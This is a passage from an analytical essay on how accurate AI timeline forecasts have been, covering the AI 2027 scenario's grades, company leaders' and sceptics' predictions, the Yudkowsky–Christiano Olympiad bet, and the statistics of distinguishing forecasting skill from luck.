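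The result depends heavily on how they combine the multipliers. The overall pace is 58–66% if each category of prediction counts equally, but if each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To see why the weighting matters, suppose those seven are exactly on pace and the other eight, spread over four categories, are at half pace. The average over the 15 predictions is then 0.73, but the average over the five categories is 0.6.

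At 58%, AI would take over programming around April 2028, and at 84%, around May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to count categories equally, which gave them the worse grade. They had a sensible reason: they are less unsure about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

Some of the individual results are also open to interpretation. For METR's time horizon at 80% success, the multiplier is 1.04 if reality is compared with a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but 0.66 if it is compared with the curve the scenario's creators had shown people, which contained an error. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

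The lowest mark was for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI development. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift is the most important part of the forecast and pointed out that it was progressing at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that uplift had risen about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower starting point. By the end of 2025 it had reached roughly the level they had assumed for the beginning of that year. They also noted that nobody can observe uplift directly. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the quantity the rest of the scenario depends on is one of the hardest to grade.

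In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* widened the estimate to 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they are combined. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, and it also wrongly expected China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Todd notes that the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. He ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

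Naam (2026) reached almost the opposite verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in the scenario are 111 times as long as those AI manages in OpenAI's own work and 114 times as long as those it manages in Google's. This partly compares two different things, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real research. But AI has to do the untidy work before it can take over AI research, and on that measure the scenario looks much worse than 70–90%.

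There is also some doubt about which forecast to grade. Todd explains that AI 2027 described its creators' modal future, the course of events they thought most likely, rather than their median forecast. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's to mid-2028. If programming is fully automated in 2029, the scenario will have been two years early and Kokotajlo's February median exactly right. Both forecasts were honest, but readers should decide now which one to grade.

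A reader of Second Thoughts also objected that AI 2027 contains two stories. In the first, AI improves quickly but in recognisable ways until early 2027. In the second, AI begins to improve itself and far surpasses human ability within months. All the grades so far concern the first story, and someone could describe 2025 and 2026 accurately but be completely wrong about 2027.

### Company leaders

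In October 2026, Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic, a more favorable assessment than their reputation would suggest. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Several of the best-known predictions by company leaders have failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all code within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that the 90% prediction had not come true by September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Amodei's prediction as missed. It also marks as missed Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the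 workforce that year.

These results are consistent with Todd's, because AI Forecast Ledger records whether something happened by the deadline, while Todd measures how late it was. A builder who always takes twice as long as promised misses every deadline, but a customer can still plan quite well by doubling the builder's estimates. AI Forecast Ledger also aims to log the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than the rest, so its tally of one success in five doesn't come from a fair sample of forecasts.

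Whether Altman's prediction counts as a miss also depends on who is grading. AI 2027 made a similar prediction for the same year, that AI systems in 2025 would "function more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it "fairly accurate".

People usually discount company leaders' forecasts because the leaders profit from early dates. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that this incentive outweighs the leaders' intelligence and knowledge, making their statements "a weak data point". The leaders' errors do lean early, as this argument predicts. But we can't infer from a motive to exaggerate how much someone has exaggerated, and if Todd is right, outsiders without that motive were further from the truth. The leaders could also have been lucky, since anyone biased towards early dates has looked good in the past few years.

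It isn't clear that Todd's rule would work for AGI. The laboratory leaders' forecasts of one to four years from early 2026, multiplied by up to three, would cover 2027 to 2038. People also may not agree on whether the forecasts were right. Another comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls Amodei saying in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away. Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that Amodei had been too optimistic. But Amodei's forecast period ended in 2026, the same year that Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced that AGI was here.

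### People who expected slow progress

Sceptics have had some clear failures too. Gary Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy". He gave no probability, so nobody can score the dismissal, but the phrase suggests he thought the forecast very unlikely to come true. Neither this dismissal nor Amodei's claim about code is enough to judge the forecaster's overall record.

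Other people stated their doubts as predictions they could check. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one that Jessica Taylor made in 2023 about a puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words with certain exact repetitions. She thought AI might solve it by 2025 but would still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked the prediction false, writing that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

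*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about what AI would still be unable to do at the end of that year. One was that, without special training or much help from other software, AI wouldn't play Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, another model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which may not be far from a child's time.

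Sceptics have done better on AI's effect on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But AI has not replaced radiologists, whose number in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures that AI Forecast Ledger cites.

Many sceptical forecasts remain unscored because they concern later dates. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, forecast that human-level AI was a decade away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more optimistic and forecast that AGI was five to ten years away. AI Forecast Ledger lists both forecasts as pending, so neither should gain or lose credit yet.

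Dan Williams, a sceptic who has partly changed his mind, concedes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the people who expect superintelligence soon have been right about where AI is heading. But he separates this from their claims about speed and scale. The distinction is useful for judging timelines, since someone can be right about AI's direction for years and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive.

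### The argument over Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, has thought about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone. By 2022 he was writing as though AI were virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people were giving this estimate too much weight because it came from Yudkowsky.

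Garfinkel's evidence was a list of older predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using little computing power to make an AI that could rewrite its own code and rapidly transform the world. Huge amounts of computing power and data have since been central to progress in AI. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the worst of these misses into account.

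The 2001 prediction is the most relevant to timelines. It gave a range of years in which something like AGI would arrive, and those years passed without it arriving.

Garfinkel described the examples as "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. In later comments on the post, after a long discussion, he said that he had used the first examples that came to mind and that he hadn't given enough support for his main claim, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also rejected the excuse that the nanotechnology forecast was like a bad school essay, because few people of that age start an organisation to prevent the disaster they predict.

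In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who works on a new subject will inevitably have a mixed record. He argued that more cautious people have cleaner records largely because they never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but suggested correcting for it, for example by treating his 90% as 45%, while still giving his general view of the world a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that being unusually original is different from having trustworthy probabilities.

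Garfinkel's distinction seems right for timelines. Yudkowsky took the possibility of powerful AI seriously long before most people did, and Ngo makes a good case that people should therefore listen to Yudkowsky's arguments. But a timeline forecast is a set of probabilities, and originality doesn't make those accurate. Ngo's correction also requires a track record, because nobody can tell whether to halve a forecaster's probabilities without knowing how often the forecaster was wrong.

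Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, would do badly on the same test. Garfinkel notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to build AI from hand-written facts that now looks like a dead end.

### A disagreement about Olympiad gold

Yudkowsky does have one numerical prediction that can be compared with a rival forecast. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave gold an 8% chance, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests.

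AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by Willison, reports that OpenAI's model worked under the same time limits as the human contestants, without tools or internet access. A comment under Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the result.

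Yudkowsky was closer, but AI Forecast Ledger goes too far in recording a "hit" for him, because he thought gold was unlikely, giving it a probability of 16%. His Brier score is 0.84², or about 0.71, against about 0.85 for Christiano. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One reader of the post gave 30%, which scores 0.49, and when asked for the reasoning said it was "just an intuition".

Christiano had worked out beforehand how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky thought gold twice as likely as Christiano did, so gold would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's. If AI failed, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, a gain of only about 10%. Christiano later added that it would be reasonable not to adjust much either way, because neither had thought about the question carefully and he had never worked in the field it concerned. But he said a gold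 medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Forecasters seldom say in advance how a result will change their timelines, though doing so makes it harder to explain the result away afterwards.

Despite this care, the wording left people confused about whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year, as Christiano explained in a comment that appears in Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The original exchange contained both versions.

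### What happens when forecasters grade themselves

Forecasters sometimes grade themselves more harshly than outsiders do. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, found reality only about a month behind the scenario after about six months, a pace of roughly 83%. A few months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave themselves 65%. Todd, Taylor and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, all published their own mistakes.

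But self-graders decide what to count, and outsiders may not notice what they left out. For the August regrade of AI 2027, its creators dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 as out of date. The benchmark predictions included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, but the computing predictions had mostly gone well, so readers would have to redo the calculation to see whether dropping both helped. Independent graders also have to decide what to count. When the volunteer who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 essay asked an AI model to find the predictions in it, the model found two valid ones that the volunteer had overlooked and missed several that the volunteer had counted.

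Graders have the most room to be generous when predictions are vague. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on pace, including several about a fictional model called Agent-1. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's site, a reader objected that Agent-1, on the project's own graph, could complete tasks that take a human between a week and a month, and that no real model came close. Another reader pointed out that companies were releasing their best models within a month or two, whereas in the scenario they seemed to keep Agent-1 to themselves for longer. A reply on behalf of the graders conceded this and said they had forgotten to mention it, so the miss was recorded only because a reader who knew the scenario well had noticed it.

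People also choose whether to publish a grade. A forecaster whose old essay predicted poorly can stop mentioning it, so readers hear disproportionately about the successful ones.

Some forecasters have made it harder to change the standards for judging a prediction after the fact. In January 2026 Cotra published a median forecast and range for METR's time horizon at 50% success, and by March she could say how far off she seemed to be. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) similarly grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

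## How many resolved questions are needed to tell skill from luck?

A forecaster who publishes clear predictions and is graded fairly can still score well by luck. Yudkowsky's advantage over Christiano is based on one question, and the XPT's comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI is based on four. In a simple example with independent questions, it takes about 84 of them before a better score is good evidence of better forecasting. Questions about AI usually aren't independent, and if they are even modestly correlated, no number of them may be enough.

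### A worked example

Suppose Ana and Ben answer a long series of yes-or-no questions about events that each have a 70% chance of happening. Ana always says 70% and Ben always says 50%. Ben's Brier score is 0.25 every time. Ana scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so her average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

In the long run, Ana is better by an average of 0.04 per question. But on any one question she is either 0.16 ahead or 0.24 behind, and the standard deviation of that difference (its typical variation) is about 0.18. Over n questions, the standard error (the uncertainty in her average lead) is 0.18 ÷ √n. Researchers commonly take a lead seriously only when it is at least twice the standard error. Ana's expected lead reaches that level at 84 questions.

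With fewer questions, Ben often wins. Ana is ahead only if more than 60% of the events happen. After four questions, Ben leads about 35% of the time. After ten, he leads 15% of the time and ties 20% of the time, and after 84 he leads only about 2% of the time. Even with 84 questions, luck will push Ana's lead below two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing that test, she needs about 170.

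The number of questions needed also depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) derives the variance of the score difference on one question as 4p(1 − p)(q − q′)², where p is the true probability and q and q′ are the two forecasts. For Ana and Ben this is 0.0336, and its square root is the 0.18 above. If Ben says 60% instead of 50%, his forecast is half as far from Ana's, and she needs four times as many questions, or 336.

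A different scoring rule doesn't help much. MacKay also describes the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Ana would need about 89 questions under that rule.

MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won his department's contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His average score was 0.002 better than that of a head of department who simply used bookmakers' odds. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin is at least about 0.02, so he concludes that he was probably lucky.

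### Why AI questions count for less

Several AI questions can depend on the same event. OpenAI's announcement of o3, for example, raised the best reported scores on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to be correlated, perhaps because they partly measure one underlying capability. People who lean towards early dates and high scores therefore do well on nearly all such questions in a year of fast progress and badly in a slow one.

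Statisticians can adjust for this. Let r be the average correlation between the score differences on any two questions, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. Then n questions count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.2, Ana's 84 questions count as 84 ÷ 17.6, or about 4.8. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the total can't exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 5. Ben would still beat Ana nearly a third of the time, however long they continued.

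The table gives the number of questions Ana needs before her expected lead is twice its standard error. All the figures are illustrative, including the 0.2, which is an assumption.

| Ben always says | Independent questions | r = 0.01 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 336 | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 50% | 84 | 520 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
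| 40% | 38 | 59 | 145 | No number is enough |
| 30% | 21 | 27 | 36 | No number is enough |

At r = 0.2, Ana could not pass this test even against someone who said 0% every time.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set, partly because correlated outcomes let forecasters benefit too much from luck. *ForecastBench* (2024), which presents a test of how well AI systems forecast, acknowledges that its statistics treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence in the differences between systems. It describes the variety of topics in the test as somewhat reassuring, but a survey entirely about AI lacks that variety. Adding questions about hydrogen prices, as the XPT did, makes the set less correlated, but skill at forecasting hydrogen prices is also less relevant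 to AGI.

A survey can have many respondents but test them on only a few outcomes. People who took the AI Digest survey could give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across seven questions, Epoch AI counts 906 valid ranges, of which about 77% contained the answer. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because all 906 ranges were scored against only seven outcomes from a single year. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for company revenue. If revenue had grown a little less, many more of the revenue ranges would have contained the answer, even though the forecasts would have been the same.

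AI questions are not perfectly correlated. Cotra graded her own answers to the survey and found that she was too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but that her revenue forecast was little more than half the actual figure. So expecting fast progress didn't help with every question, even in a year when progress was fast.

Spreading questions over many years would help, because a surprise in one year need not recur in the next. But if r is 0.2 within each year, a year of questions is worth at most five independent ones, however many the survey asks. Ana would need about 17 years to accumulate 84, even if the years were independent. Annual surveys that began in 2025 would reach that number in 2041, too late to help choose between forecasts of 2027 and 2035.

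### Picking forecasters after the results are in

Luck is harder to rule out when people notice a forecaster only because of a good result. In the AI Digest survey, Cotra came 3rd of 421, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. If someone had named those two in advance and the ranking were random, the chance of both reaching the top 14 would be (14 ÷ 421) × (13 ÷ 420), or about 0.1%.

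But Epoch AI named them after the results were known. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 well-known forecasters had entered and a writer might have mentioned any of them for doing well. Chance alone would then put about one of them in the top 14 on average (30 × 14 ÷ 421), and two or more there about a quarter of the time. Someone who already considered Cotra and Wildeford the two best entrants could reasonably treat their ranks as stronger evidence than someone who would have been equally impressed by any of the 30.

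Someone could have picked out the AI Futures Project's staff as a group beforehand. AI Futures Project reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. These are only the staff members who agreed to show their names, and colleagues who share a view of AI are likely to do well or badly together, so their three good ranks are weaker evidence than the same ranks from three strangers would be. Still, they did especially well both on the Cybench question, where the median forecast was too low, and on the question about public concern about technology, where it was too high. A general tendency to expect rapid change would have helped with the first and hurt with the second.

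The ranks also depend on what people knew and which questions they answered. Every question was optional (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Cotra answered about a week before the o3 announcement, which makes her third place more impressive. Kokotajlo also answered before it, and came 8th among the 138 early respondents on the leaderboard. But the ranking is based on only ten resolved questions.

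The best forecaster may not win even a 100-question tournament if enough people compete. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 100 independent questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

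This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the true probabilities and so get nearly the same score. The others make larger errors in different directions, which usually hurts their scores, but in a big field some will happen to err towards what actually occurs. For example, suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening. Someone who always says 50% gets a total score of 25. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random each time will average 26, which is worse, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. If dozens of people do this, several will probably beat the perfect forecaster.

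The result is less extreme when nobody is very accurate. When Aldous gave all the contestants errors between 15 and 45 points, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect. Comparing two forecasters chosen in advance is also a better test of skill than looking at who wins the tournament. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points in 78% of the simulated tournaments.

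Aldous warns that his main model is unrealistic because it treats people's errors as independent, whereas real contestants see the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. He also tried a version in which half of the contestants always guessed too high and half too low. Some of these biased contestants did better than the accurate ones whenever more or fewer events happened than the true probabilities implied. Similarly, in a year of surprisingly fast AI progress, survey respondents who habitually expect too much may rank above those with more sensible probabilities.

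Some contestants may also gamble deliberately. In simulations from *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), honest, highly skilled forecasters got worse average scores than equally skilled rivals who moved their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100% at random.

### Shane Legg's long-held date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, could soon have one prominent success. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, December 2009), he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He then gave probabilities for the first time, with 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the mean and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. By his own account he started with 2025, although people often say he has predicted 2028 since 1999. He left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011.

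Legg's recent forecasts use a different term, "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

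If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, many people will credit Legg with foreseeing it decades ahead. How strongly that success would indicate skill depends on how many other people had offered dates. Suppose 100 people made forecasts in 1999. One had real insight and a 50% chance of being right to within two years. The other 99 picked years at random from the following century, so each had a 5% chance. On average, about five of the guessers would be right (99 × 0.05 = 4.95). Someone who turned out to be right would therefore have only about a 9% chance of being the one with insight (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.95)). That is up from 1% before the result, but luck would still be the more likely explanation.

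Real forecasters' dates cluster rather than spread evenly over a century. More than half of the AGI researchers' predictions in the data that Grace corrected were for 10 to 25 years ahead. Legg's dates of 2025 and 2028 were also in that range, 16 and 19 years ahead when he wrote the post in 2009, so many of his colleagues could claim a similar success. Tim Tyler, a commenter under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, pointed out that his own 2008 estimate agreed with Legg's to the year.

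Another commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90% confident in an 18-year range when other people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both AI and theoretical neuroscience, and that the few he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted they were probably a biased sample. If his reasoning came from rare knowledge, a success would count for more than a lucky guess. But no one could tell from the date alone whether the neuroscience had helped him or whether he had simply been right to expect computers to keep improving.

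Legg deserves credit for keeping almost the same forecast for so long. Someone who announces a new date every few years has many chances to be right, and admirers can later quote the most accurate one.

One outcome can also be strong evidence when two people disagree sharply beforehand. Suppose a sceptic gives minimal AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2028, while Legg gives it 65%. By the calculation Christiano used for the Olympiad, if it arrives, Legg's credibility relative to the sceptic's rises thirteenfold (65 ÷ 5). If it doesn't, the sceptic's credibility relative to Legg's rises by a factor of about 2.7 (95 ÷ 35). Its arrival would be a good reason to trust Legg over that sceptic, but no reason to trust him over anyone else who had said 65%, even someone who guessed.

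The two would also have to agree that minimal AGI had arrived. Legg predicted in 2009 that when AGI did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

### Superforecasters were accurate again the next year

Political forecasting has much better evidence of lasting skill. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Six teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), all the teams answered the same questions, which covered several subjects and looked a few weeks to several months ahead. A single trend was unlikely to settle both an election in one country and a border dispute in another, so the questions were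 probably much less correlated than a set of AI benchmarks.

The project picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in the first year, called them superforecasters, and scored them on new questions the following year. Because the organisers chose them before the new results came in, luck in the first year could not raise their scores in the second.

About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which takes its figures from Tetlock's *Superforecasting*. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% of them would have finished in the top 2% again. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, which is high but leaves some room for luck. A forecaster who was two standard deviations above average in one year would therefore be expected to be 1.3 standard deviations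 above average in the next.

Accounts differ on whether the superforecasters' results fell back towards the average. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, write that the expected fall did not occur for two years in a row. AI Impacts, in a blog post about the same evidence, mentions some fall. The project put superforecasters together in elite teams, which may have offset part of it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* says that members of these teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and question one another. So the 70% figure partly reflects better working conditions, though luck alone is a very poor explanation for accuracy over hundreds of questions.

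A similar check on AI forecasters will soon be possible. The AI Digest's second survey, which closed in January 2026, asked about AI at the end of that year. Once those questions resolve, anyone can look up how the leaders from 2025 did, and this time the forecasters to check will have been chosen before the results are known. But Todd found that most forecasters underestimated AI in 2026 too, so someone who habitually expects fast progress could rank well in both years. Results will be better evidence of skill on questions where AI, or the public's reaction to it, changed less than most people expected.

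## Does accuracy about the next few years carry over to the date of AGI?

The next few surveys may show that some people are better than others at forecasting AI a year ahead, but their AGI dates would deserve extra trust only if that skill carries over to much longer-range and vaguer questions. Two projects have compared the long-range views of accurate short-range forecasters with everyone else's, and neither found a difference.

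### What accurate forecasters believe

The XPT's organisers compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with the same people's estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were very slightly less accurate at predicting benchmark results than those who expected it later. Epoch AI reports mean scores of −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

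Neither result is strong. The XPT result concerns risk rather than dates, and someone who expects AGI as late as 2080 can still think it will probably kill everyone by 2100. The AI Digest comparison does concern dates, but it covers only five benchmarks in one year, and only about a tenth of the volunteers expected HLMI later than 2040.

Luck could also have hidden a real relationship in the XPT. If, for example, skill explained a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). With 169 participants, the margin of error is also about 0.15, so the organisers could easily have missed the relationship.

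Skill could carry over even if its correlation with worry is zero. If the right probability for some disaster is 10%, skilled forecasters might all say 10%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and the other half say 19%. Both groups would average 10%, so skill and worry would be uncorrelated even though only the skilled forecasters are right. To detect this before 2100, the organisers would have to check whether accurate participants agree with one another more closely than inaccurate ones do.

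If accurate and inaccurate participants give similar ranges of answers, as they did in the XPT, listening only to the accurate ones won't change anyone's estimate much.

### Agreeing about benchmarks but not about AGI

An AGI date depends on how fast AI will improve and on how much improvement AGI requires. Short-run questions mostly test the first judgement.

Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 when the two compared views, while Erdil, who has since co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI points out that someone can have a late date without expecting benchmark scores to rise more slowly, because they may think the scores reveal less about progress towards HLMI. It describes this as a crucial difference between the two men.

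Suppose Ana and Ben agree that AI can now complete software tasks that take a person three hours, and that this length doubles every six months. Ana thinks AI that can complete month-long tasks, or about 170 hours of work, will be AGI. That takes about six doublings, so she expects AGI in three years. Ben expects month-long tasks in the same year, but he thinks most jobs also need abilities that no benchmark measures, and that AI will take another thirty years to develop them. For the next three years, Ana and Ben will make the same forecasts about every benchmark and get the same scores for accuracy.

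RE-Bench gives one good reason to take Ben's side seriously. It tests machine learning research with tidy problems that give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. The AI Digest's volunteers forecast the RE-Bench score almost perfectly, but they could have done so without any idea of when AI will be able to do real AI research.

Questions about AI's practical effects are more useful here. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates predict, but become useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. The leading companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even these enthusiastic volunteers expected. That counts against a late date based on AI being slow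 to become useful. Ben could still be right, because customers might pay a great deal for a tool that leaves the hardest parts of the job to people.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Researchers have a little evidence from outside AI on whether forecasting skill holds at longer time horizons. People who claim it doesn't usually cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of the book's experts "declined toward chance five years out", in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes.

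In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) went back to Tetlock's results. Tetlock had asked for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The book's "long-term" results therefore mostly concern forecasts of three to five years. Muehlhauser also found that accuracy had fallen less over that period than the claim had led him to assume.

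In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored two sets of forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated the chance that various national borders would change. The first group included four specialists in nuclear weapons. The second included eleven, and nine specialists in border disputes or secession. The rest were well-educated generalists.

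The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. One comparison forecast always predicted no change. The other always gave the percentage of cases in which change occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question and period | Specialists | Other forecasters | True average rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
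| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists did well, giving an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. They spent only about a minute on each country. The border specialists also knew their subject, but they were no more accurate than the generalists over any period.

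A short-range advantage can last. The nuclear specialists were slightly ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, while the border specialists were never ahead. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. These results are the most encouraging evidence for judging AGI forecasters by their short-run records.

This evidence is also thin, because the specialists' success depends heavily on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only ones that became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They calculate the specialists' lead from 126 combinations of country and period, but these overlap. Pakistan's tests in 1998, for example, helped to settle several of them.

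Unlike AI forecasters, the nuclear forecasters answered the same question for every date, such as whether Pakistan would have declared a bomb by 2002, 2007 or 2022. AI forecasters earn their records on benchmarks and revenue, but people want to trust them about AGI, which is a different question as well as a more distant one. Nuclear specialists could also learn from the countries that had already built a bomb, so they knew which steps came first and could see who was taking them. In 1997 one specialist wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring a bomb and that North Korea, which tested one nine years later, was 5 to 10 years away.

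### When the better forecasters agree with everyone else

In 1997 Tetlock also asked the forecasters how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better.

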